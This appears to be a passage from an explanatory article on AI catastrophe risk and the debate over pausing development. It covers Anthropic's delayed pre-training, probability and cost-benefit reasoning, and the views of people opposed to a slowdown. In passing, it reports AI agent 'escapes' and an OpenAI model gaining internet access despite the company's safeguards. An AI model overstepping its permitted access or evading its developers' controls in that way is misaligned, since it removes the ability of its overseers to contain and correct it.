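On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next leading model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the long and expensive stage that gives a model its basic abilities. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety and security work, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller experiments continued during the delay.

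No leading AI company had paused in response to the open letter of 2023. The escapes were new evidence about what AI agents do, whereas the comet that hit Jupiter made asteroid searches respectable but gave astronomers little information about the danger to Earth.

Several claims in this dispute were still speculative when Yampolskiy made his list in 2021. Sceptics had said that developers could contain a dangerous system and that a machine without a body could do no harm. The first claim now looks doubtful for the most capable systems, and the second was wrong in at least one respect, because a machine without a body can harm other people's computers. OpenAI's model gained internet access despite the company's safeguards, which shows that an agent can do things its developers have tried to prevent. This is some evidence against LeCun's view, but gaining internet access falls far short of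 trying to gain power or avoid being switched off.

The incidents do not establish that AI could cause human extinction. Extinction would also require machines capable of overpowering everyone who tried to stop them, but OpenAI was able to halt its own training. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction. She judges that escapes like these were 90% likely to have happened by now if AI will cause extinction, and 60% likely if it won't, since any system that is good at hacking may sometimes get out. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so her estimate should rise to about 7%.

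### The case against slowing down

Several influential people still oppose a slowdown. Donald Trump has been sceptical of the calls for one. UA.News reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees with Amodei and Altman. The outlet also points out that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for Nvidia. Huang's financial interest is a reason to check his arguments, but it doesn't refute them. In 2025 he said that Amodei seemed to think AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Huang said the way to develop it safely was in the open.

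Sacks worried that a flood of state rules would damage start-ups. Amodei says his proposals should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves regulators to decide which companies those are, so smaller developers can't yet tell whether they would be covered.

Others fear losing a race. One expert who answered Field complained that the United States was restricting AI while enemy nations overtook it. OpenAI shares part of this concern. A careful company may lose to a careless one, so OpenAI wants the whole industry to adopt common safety rules. But if competitors agreed among themselves to slow down, a court might treat them as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

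All of these people could accept that AI is dangerous and still oppose a particular pause. Suppose a six-week delay would cost $5 billion and cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth. If the catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, the delay is worth its cost only if the catastrophe was more than 50% likely to begin with. If it would do $1 trillion of damage, anything above 5% is enough. Someone who thinks a rival would build the same system six weeks later might put the reduction at zero, in which case no probability would justify the delay.
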